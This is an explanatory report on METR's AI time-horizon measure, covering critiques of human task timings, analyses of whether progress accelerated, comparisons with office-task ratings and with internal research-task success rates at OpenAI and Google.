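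On the existing data, uncertainty about human times seems to affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler changed the treatment of the times in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although a consistent error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested bias is that METR may have assigned its most skilled people to its hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

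### Weaker results where judgment matters

METR's earlier tasks all had answers that a program could check. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, because the program can reward every correct answer. Such training is much harder when nobody can quickly judge the work, as with the choice of a research direction. METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgment.

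In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff rated the designs. The staff found none of the designs useful for their own research, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These failures are hard to express as time horizons. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, yet models that could complete week-long programming tasks scored arguments worse than people did. The difficulty of scoring must therefore come from something other than length. Designing a useful test may take a long time as well as good judgment, so models could fail at it because of its length or the judgment it requires.

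There are also few such tasks, so METR can't predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned what benchmarks measure, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

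The suite-wide horizon could change considerably if METR gave these tasks more weight. A one-week horizon describes performance on tasks with checkable answers, mainly in software, and is weak evidence of whether a model could do a week of a researcher's work.

### Did progress speed up?

A constant doubling time appears as a straight line when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If progress accelerates, the line bends upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for such a bend in four measures of progress, mostly using data from 2023 onwards.

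The four measures were METR's time horizon, from version 1.1 of the suite; Epoch AI's own index; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For the last two, Epoch AI used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. This allows comparisons between models that didn't all take the same tests.

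Epoch AI then compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola. Curves with more parameters nearly always fit past data more closely, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to the early models only, measured how well it predicted results over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so the test does not establish a precise rate. It also does not prove that written reasoning caused the speedup, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at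 around the same time.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best, with no break in the trend. In this benchmark, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such restricted conditions. These conditions also leave little room for the long cycles of testing and repair that help agents with METR's longer tasks, so a model that had improved mainly at long tasks would gain less on WeirdML. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real acceleration.

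The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way, and METR's later results on judgment are a reason to take that warning seriously.

The researchers also repeated the analysis with four ways of choosing and spacing the models. One used only major releases, and another filled in values between releases, so that a developer who released models more often would not seem to improve faster. The conclusions held in all four. However, none of these checks changed the tasks, and METR's change of task suite had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

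Progress also accelerated on METR's old suite, where the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks therefore increased the acceleration but did not create it. The acceleration could still come from something both suites share, such as a range of task lengths that models move through unusually easily. Nguyen and Fithian argue that such a range exists between two and 30 minutes.

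In a later estimate, from November, METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explained much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence for this. The change came about a year after the first reasoning models, so it can't be the same break that Epoch AI found.

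## Whether equal increases in human time mean equal gains

METR's chart of time horizons gives every doubling the same height. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 therefore seems to have gained as much as one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours. Reading the chart this way assumes that tasks get harder for an AI model by the same amount with each doubling of the time a person needs. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's results and found a range of task lengths where it fails.

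### A curve in place of a straight line

METR's formula can be written as

log-odds of success = a − β × f(log t)

where a is the model's ability, t is the task's human time, f(log t) is the difficulty of a task of that length, and β sets how sharply success depends on difficulty. METR makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend but, in their version, never turns downwards. All 26 AI models share one curve. METR had tried a separate spline for each model, and these predicted no better than its usual method.

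A fuller version uses item response theory. It gives each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve, and accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family. It also gives less weight to repeated runs of a task, since they usually agree.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the predictions on held-out tasks. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results in the fifth, rotating through all five. Both new versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models the gain was too small to rule out chance, so the evidence for the new versions depends on the pooled results.

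The fitted difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A made-up example shows how this can create a jump. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit each time human time doubles, except that the four doublings from 2 to 32 minutes add only one unit in total. Suppose also that six successive models each improve by one unit.

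| Ability | 50% horizon | Growth from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 seconds | – |
| 1 | 1 minute | 2-fold |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 2-fold |
| 3 | 32 minutes | 16-fold |
| 4 | 64 minutes | 2-fold |
| 5 | 128 minutes | 2-fold |

The fourth model's horizon jumps, but its ability grew no faster than the others'. Real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which makes the jump less sharp. Still, in Nguyen and Fithian's results, models with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have fairly similar chances of success at every task length plotted, from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

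The flat stretch may partly reflect how people spend their time. METR reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), quotes this as a reason to distrust the human times. Reading time makes a task longer for a person but barely harder for a model. Nguyen and Fithian do not test this explanation.

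### Minutes or ability?

METR's chart doesn't show a jump like the one in the table, because METR fits a straight line to tasks of all lengths at once. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's chart, the two nearly coincided (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The ability estimates matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did.

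METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability, but its labels in minutes can be wrong. Some of the corrected horizons for models in the 2-to-15-minute range fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the curves give nearly the same results, so the correction mostly affects estimates for GPT-4-era models.

The close match between models' abilities and their horizons on METR's chart also means that the flat stretch can't explain much of the apparent acceleration in 2024. If models had only seemed to speed up because they were crossing that stretch, their abilities should have risen more steadily than their horizons.

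The match is less surprising because, when all models share the same β, a model's fitted ability depends only on its weighted number of successes, not on which tasks it completed. The models then stay in the same order under any conversion of ability into minutes, as long as more ability always means more minutes. The order can still change if METR adds or removes tasks.

Critics of METR argue that the time horizon adds little, because they can roughly reproduce its upward trend from each model's overall accuracy, without knowing which tasks the model solved. But overall accuracy stayed informative for years only because METR's tasks vary so much in length. The human times also relate the result to how long the tasks take people, which a score like "60% correct" doesn't do.

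### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain too. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true time. For tasks with only an expert's estimate, 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports an error in the times for a task its author wrote for HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's suite. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

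METR treats each human time as exact when it calculates a horizon. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty in these times, the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider, while the doubling time hardly changed.

ErnestScribbler considered a consistent error of a factor of 2.3, which is about the typical difference between one person's time and another's. Such an error would move the whole chart up or down by 1.2 doublings. At a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later than METR's chart indicates.

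Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, writes in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If they did, ErnestScribbler's correction for these failures, which lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%, is too large.

### Witkin's objections

Witkin argues that METR's results support no meaningful conclusions, partly because its tasks are unlike real work. The more damaging objection concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that about three people completed each task. METR also paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. It gave bonuses for speed, but only to the fastest person on each task.

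METR's own data suggest that its task times are longer than people who know the code would need. On problems from METR's codebase, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR hired for timing. A task timed at five hours might take someone who knows the code less than an hour.

The usual defence is that such errors change the scale of the chart but not the growth rate. Witkin replies that the errors probably vary with task length. A specialist can't save much time on a one-minute task but might finish a long one much faster, so better timings would bring the measured task lengths closer together and make growth look slower.

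Witkin is right that such an error would mean a slower trend, but only a very large one would remove the exponential growth. METR's tasks span a range of about 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings. If the shortest times are right and the longest are five times too long, the true range would be 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings, and a seven-month doubling time would become eight and a half months.

Estimates of recent growth are more vulnerable to errors in task length because they cover fewer doublings. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year apart, the horizon grew from about one hour to 12. If the factor by which METR overstated task length were twice as large for 12-hour tasks as for one-hour tasks, the true growth would be sixfold, and the doubling time over that year would rise from 3.3 months to 4.6. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, raised a similar concern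 about the acceleration in 2025, because METR had timed few of its longest tasks.

The bias could also go the other way if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, as ErnestScribbler suspects, but METR would have to release more data to settle this.

Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times, and predicts that intervals for those times would be "enormous". ErnestScribbler's 14% is a partial answer, because random errors in individual tasks mostly cancel out across a suite of this size. But the calculation can't correct for a biased choice of people, which the factor of 2.3 represents better.

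Readers defended METR by pointing out that other groups have also found exponential growth in time horizons. Witkin replied on the website of Transformer, which published the critique, that the other benchmarks share METR's faults, since many use guessed human times and AI developers train their models for all of them. Agreement between these benchmarks is therefore weaker support for METR's finding than it seems, but it still makes it less likely that the trend comes from a peculiarity of METR's own tasks.

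### Public tasks and a few decisive ones

Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. By Witkin's count, almost two-thirds of the HCAST task families that could be checked were public or had public solutions.

Barry tested part of this by removing the 34 tasks, about 15% of the suite, that have both the problem and a solution published in METR's collections. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some up and some down. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on those tasks, but the test doesn't cover tasks whose answers are available elsewhere on the internet.

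Opus 4.6 was the exception, as its horizon fell by 40% without the public tasks, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five long tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. It may just be very good at the kind of optimisation these tasks require. But most of its apparent twofold lead over GPT-5.2 would disappear without the public tasks if GPT-5.2's horizon changed as little as most other models' did.

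Critics complained about this sensitivity in 2025, when the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours. METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range, largely cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, and their descriptions were public. A developer could therefore have raised its model's horizon considerably by training on similar problems. Developers also have commercial reasons to train models on such work, so a horizon could rise faster than general software ability even if nobody tried to influence METR's result.

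A few tasks could have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks that take humans one to two hours but none of the roughly six that take two to four hours. Those failures pulled the fitted curve down and gave the model a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

### One model, several horizons

The statistical method can also change a model's horizon. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program contained a term that penalised steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the term shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

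Failures on very short tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. METR's logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail such tasks, but models occasionally do. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

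Noise in the human times has a similar effect on strong models. The longest recorded times are probably long partly because METR overestimated them, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to have been a little lucky. Barry estimated the effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The table shows how these choices affect Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

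| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 12 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Public tasks left out and corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The shared slope predicted held-out results best of the curves Barry tried, which is a good reason to prefer the estimate of about eight hours to the estimate of 12. The correction for noise is much less certain, as Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Capping all task lengths at eight hours shortened recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

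All five figures lie within METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, but only because that interval is so wide. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method. Kwa wrote in January of having "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

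### Growth curves that fit equally well

A steady doubling time also assumes exponential growth. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an item response model to version 1.1 of METR's suite with four shapes of growth: exponential, quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levelled off at a maximum. The quadratic and power-law curves could accelerate. All four shapes fit the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts of when models would reach long horizons.

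| Shape | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon. The 125-year figure comes from forecasters who use it as a sign that AI could automate programming. Kwa gives a similar example from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which changing one assumption about how quickly growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

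Kwa replied to Moss that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the older results would probably rule out some of the shapes. Moss then added the older models, and the four shapes still fit about equally well. All of them fit poorly around a visible bend in the data, which is similar to the break Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived.

Moss's analysis gives more reason to doubt forecasts than estimates of past progress. Its exponential version gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval: 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own figure.

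The choice of tasks can affect the growth rate more than timing errors do. The new suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* shortened the doubling time for models since 2024 by 18%, compared with less than 10% for any of ErnestScribbler's changes.

Defining the horizon differently can change the rate far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the length of the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

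Much of that difference arises because the curves of success against task length have similar slopes for people and models. People's success falls more gradually, but the slopes are close enough that a small improvement in the model greatly shifts the point where the curves cross. If people's curve is 72% as steep as the models' and neither slope changes, the crossing point moves 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, which is the ratio found here. The crossing point also depends heavily on how often people failed, and METR doubts that those failures reflect much about the tasks.

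### Disagreement over 80% horizons

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. An 80% horizon can be defined by a model's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or by its average success rate over all tasks of that length. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy for a model, with a 99% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. Averaging the log-odds gives an 89% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, but the model completes only about 70% of all one-hour tasks. One hour is therefore within the model's 80% horizon by the first definition but beyond it by the second.

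The average over all tasks is more useful to someone who wants to delegate work to a model. Using that average, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

Kwa and Barry agreed about which definition matters, but replied that METR's method already comes close to it because it fits the curve to every run, on both easy and hard tasks. Moss conceded that METR does not calculate the figure for a task of average difficulty, but still doubted that its method gives the true average. Barry had built a similar model that produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because some tasks had only estimated human times. Errors in those estimates make tasks of the same length look more varied in difficulty than they are.

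METR's raw results support Kwa and Barry. In the original study, the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon of less than one minute. Many of those tasks take only a few seconds, though, so the average success rate could hide failures on the longer ones. Barry's other checks also suggest that METR's 80% figures are more often too short than too long.

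But METR warns that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the same two numbers determine the whole success curve. To measure 99% horizons, Kwa thinks METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, more than the 228 in its entire suite.

### Tasks longer than a day

Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly straight part of their curve may not continue beyond the longest tasks in their data, which take about 30 hours. Difficulty could flatten again or rise more steeply, and METR's usual method would not detect the change.

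Cotra gives a reason to expect the ability needed to level off as tasks get longer. One person usually has to do all of a one-hour repair, because each step depends on the one before, whereas a project that takes months often divides into pieces that different people can do at the same time. If every large project were a collection of shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on a project of any size, and its time horizon could grow enormously with little further gain in ability.

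Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into self-contained pieces would fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up six months of work might take two months. Cotra mentions a proposal to measure long tasks by how quickly a large team could finish them, which would count only the work that can't be done in parallel.

The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. All of METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, while most months-long work involves other people. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or only someone who works alone. METR could not answer this question from its data because it had no tasks in which a model works with a person over time.

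## Task length outside software tests

Most time horizon estimates come from software tasks, where a longer task usually has more steps that depend on one another. In other fields, a task can take a person longer without being much harder for an AI model. Task length then does little to separate strong models from weak ones, and a very small rise in success rates can produce a very large rise in the time horizon.

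### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons from the published scores of nine existing benchmarks. Many of these had no usable data on how long the tasks take people, so METR estimated those times. The table shows how it did so for eight of the tests the paper discusses.

| Test | Content | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Thomas Kwa's typical times on similar problems (8, 20 or 40 minutes) |
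| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's times on 28 problems, 24 of them solved |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | A 180-minute exam divided among 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Computer use from screen images | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for people's failures |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Records of people doing the tasks |
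| Tesla's self-driving software | Driving | Distance, at 30 mph in cities and 60 on highways |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

Some benchmarks publish separate scores for easy and hard items, which let METR estimate how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed the same slope as in its own suite. When METR tested this shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were within a factor of two of those from the full method.

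On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Results on METR's own suite were in the middle of that range. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

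The short horizons for computer use had at least one cause unrelated to task length. OSWorld's designers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures they sampled, often after the agent had planned the right steps. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that people took a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld's tasks, but the best systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of them. The same systems could retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read.

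METR considers each of these results noisy but thinks that together they suggest a similar trend. The results are weaker evidence about work in general. Apart from driving, all the data come from benchmarks, which nearly always take little effort to score and are therefore easy to train on. These benchmarks also barely test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

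### Long videos and expensive jobs

On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If success kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. METR could have reported a horizon of over 16 hours, but decided the link between video length and difficulty was too weak.

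People can skip through a long video, so its length is a poor guide even to how long a person needs to answer questions about it. Long videos might also contain more irrelevant footage. METR therefore tested the effect of relevant footage alone, using CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed to answer a question. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions and found that doubling the relevant footage lowered success by only about 0.9 percentage points, which could have been chance.

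METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. A question about a two-hour film may depend on the same number of scenes as a question about a short clip. If so, a longer video doesn't increase n in the formula p^n, which gives the chance of completing n independent steps that each succeed with probability p.

Price is also a poor measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant correlation with what the jobs paid. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem similar to the tasks in other software benchmarks.

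METR therefore excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, the odds of success fell by a factor of less than 1.28 each time task length doubled. The average factor in METR's own suite is about 1.8.

### Workers' ratings of AI answers

Ordinary office tasks fall well below that minimum. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They kept tasks that involve text and for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these into 12,078 specific assignments, most of which would take a person between one and ten hours.

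For each assignment, five of 41 models wrote an answer of no more than 700 words. People with experience of the work estimated how long each assignment would take and rated each answer from 1 to 9. They rated 60% of answers 7 or higher, which meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. The fitted curve puts the models' combined success rate at about 68% on ten-minute tasks, 62% on 100-minute tasks and 55% on 1,000-minute tasks, and it falls to 50% at roughly 100 hours. The newest models in the study date from the third quarter of 2025, when METR put GPT-5's horizon at no more than about three and a half hours.

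For each tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, so the odds fell by a factor of 1.3. Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in the same way and found a slope of 1.08, four times as steep. METR's average slope for individual models is about 2.0 by the same measure.

Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but the estimates would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. METR's suite also includes tasks of a few seconds, which models almost never fail, but leaving out the shortest tasks hardly changed METR's slope.

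Mertens and colleagues think a more important reason may be that METR's tasks have more definite answers. Subject matter alone can't be the explanation, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together. Scoring probably matters more, since one bug can make a program fail its tests, whereas a manager may accept a report with a small flaw.

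The 700-word limit may also have affected the slope. Mertens and colleagues point out that it could have hurt the answers to long tasks, in which case the true curve would be even flatter. But the limit could also have made the measured curve flatter than the true one, because an answer to a week-long assignment had no more room for mistakes than an answer to a short one.

Differences in success rates between fields had little to do with task length. Models had the lowest success rate on legal tasks, 49.8%, but longer legal tasks were not detectably harder than shorter ones. Text tasks from construction took slightly longer on average than legal tasks, yet models succeeded on 68.4% of them.

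Models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, long sums showed differences between models that were not visible on short ones. Newer models, however, outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length.

### What a shallow slope does to a horizon

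When success barely depends on task length, a small gain in ability makes the 50% horizon much longer. Suppose a model completes half of all ten-hour tasks, so its horizon is ten hours, and its successor does slightly better at every length. The table shows how much the horizon grows with the slope Mertens and colleagues found and with METR's average slope.

| Success on ten-hour tasks rises from 50% to | Growth in horizon, office tasks | Growth in horizon, METR's tasks |
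|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 55% | 5.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 60% | 32-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 70% | about 1,400-fold | 2.7-fold |

With the shallow slope, raising the success rate on ten-hour tasks from 50% to 60% extends the horizon from ten hours to 320, or eight working weeks. Someone who delegates such tasks would see one more success in every ten.

The actual results differ just as much depending on the measure. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. Over the same period, the length of task they could complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, growing more than 40-fold.

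That doubling time is shorter than the roughly four months METR found for models since 2024, which suggests faster progress on office tasks, but success rates suggest slower progress. With METR's average slope, doubling every four months for 15 months would raise success on tasks of a fixed length from 60% to about 93%.

The two measures also give opposite results on whether progress was faster for high-quality work. For answers better than an average worker's, the horizon doubled every 1.6 months, faster than for merely acceptable answers, but the failure rate took longer to halve (3.2 to 4.5 years, compared with 2.2 to 2.8). Mertens and colleagues describe progress at the higher standard as faster, which is true only of the horizons. They acknowledge that doubling times depend on the slope, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

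A shallow slope also makes the horizon depend heavily on the required success rate. The best models of mid-2024 could do 90-minute tasks with 60% success, but the horizon at 80% success never exceeded about five minutes during the study.

If the curve is steep, workers would also experience a threshold effect, which Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave". With a shallow curve, success improves gradually at all task lengths, a pattern they call a "rising tide". Their results support the rising tide for text work that fits in a single prompt, but they tested no tasks in which a model has to open files, use software or talk to people repeatedly.

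### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to measure how well their agents do on research tasks from within the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that OpenAI researchers delegated to agents and groups them by how long a person would need. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human intervention. The last two rows of this table were calculated for this report by drawing the type of curve METR uses through the middle of each group.

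| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Task length clearly mattered more for research code than it did in the workers' ratings. In October, doubling the length cut the odds of success by a factor of about 1.6, close to METR's average of 1.8. This is likely because research code, like METR's tasks, has to work.

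The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, but the 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, because the curve became shallower as it rose. The 80% figures are rough, since they lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. Changes in what researchers delegated could account for some of the growth. They may have learned which tasks suit agents, or handed over harder ones as the agents improved.

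The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% success for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring, like the video questions, may take a person hours of watching but require few decisions.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. It says some components are being automated but people remain involved.

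### A thirtyfold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such figures contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons for comparable models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark-based horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

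For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam used horizons inferred from scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability rather than measured directly. As a check, in METR's own results from November, the best models had a 50% success horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. In METR's 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, the best models' 80% horizon would now be about 7 to 10 hours.

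The figure of 26.7 hours therefore looks about three or four times too long, and the ratios of 133 and 177 are too high. Even 7 to 10 hours is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the thirtyfold gap doesn't depend on the index. The choice of 80% doesn't fully explain the gap either, because at 50%, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's results.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The difference in growth is smaller at 50%, where OpenAI's horizon grew 2.6-fold over seven months and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies 3.9-fold growth. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, horizons around 10 minutes are also poor evidence about growth.

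### Why real tasks have shorter horizons

Familiarity with the project could explain much of the gap, since the people METR times know little about the project. On problems from METR's own code, insiders were 5 to 18 times faster. If they were that much faster on all of METR's tasks, a 40-hour task would take them 2 to 8 hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, this difference alone could explain most of the gap at 50%. But insiders may have a smaller advantage on other tasks.

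Timing errors are a less likely cause, since the consistent error that ErnestScribbler considered would change METR's horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam lists among critics' responses. A researcher can ask for a speedup that the hardware doesn't allow, whereas METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its tests. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks of every length are impossible. With METR's average slope, this would divide the 50% horizon by 1.5 and the 80% horizon by five. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

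The definition of success also differs. OpenAI's figures count tasks that agents finished without intervention, so an agent that stops to ask a sensible question may count as having failed. Results differ when agents get some help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

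Anthropic's measure weights tasks by human working time and also allows supervision. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The 26% figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates.

Real work also has goals that are hard to state and results that are hard to check. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgment and about "AI slop", although the agents had helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. Newsroom America reported that METR found a similar weakness when its staff judged models' work. An agent can pass every test on a benchmark and still produce work that a researcher would not use.

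Naam is right that nobody should read a 40-hour benchmark horizon as 40 hours of a professional's work. METR gives the same warning about an eight-hour horizon. But the internal figures don't show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the agents would require giving the same agents both sets of tasks, with human times from people who had the same knowledge of each project.
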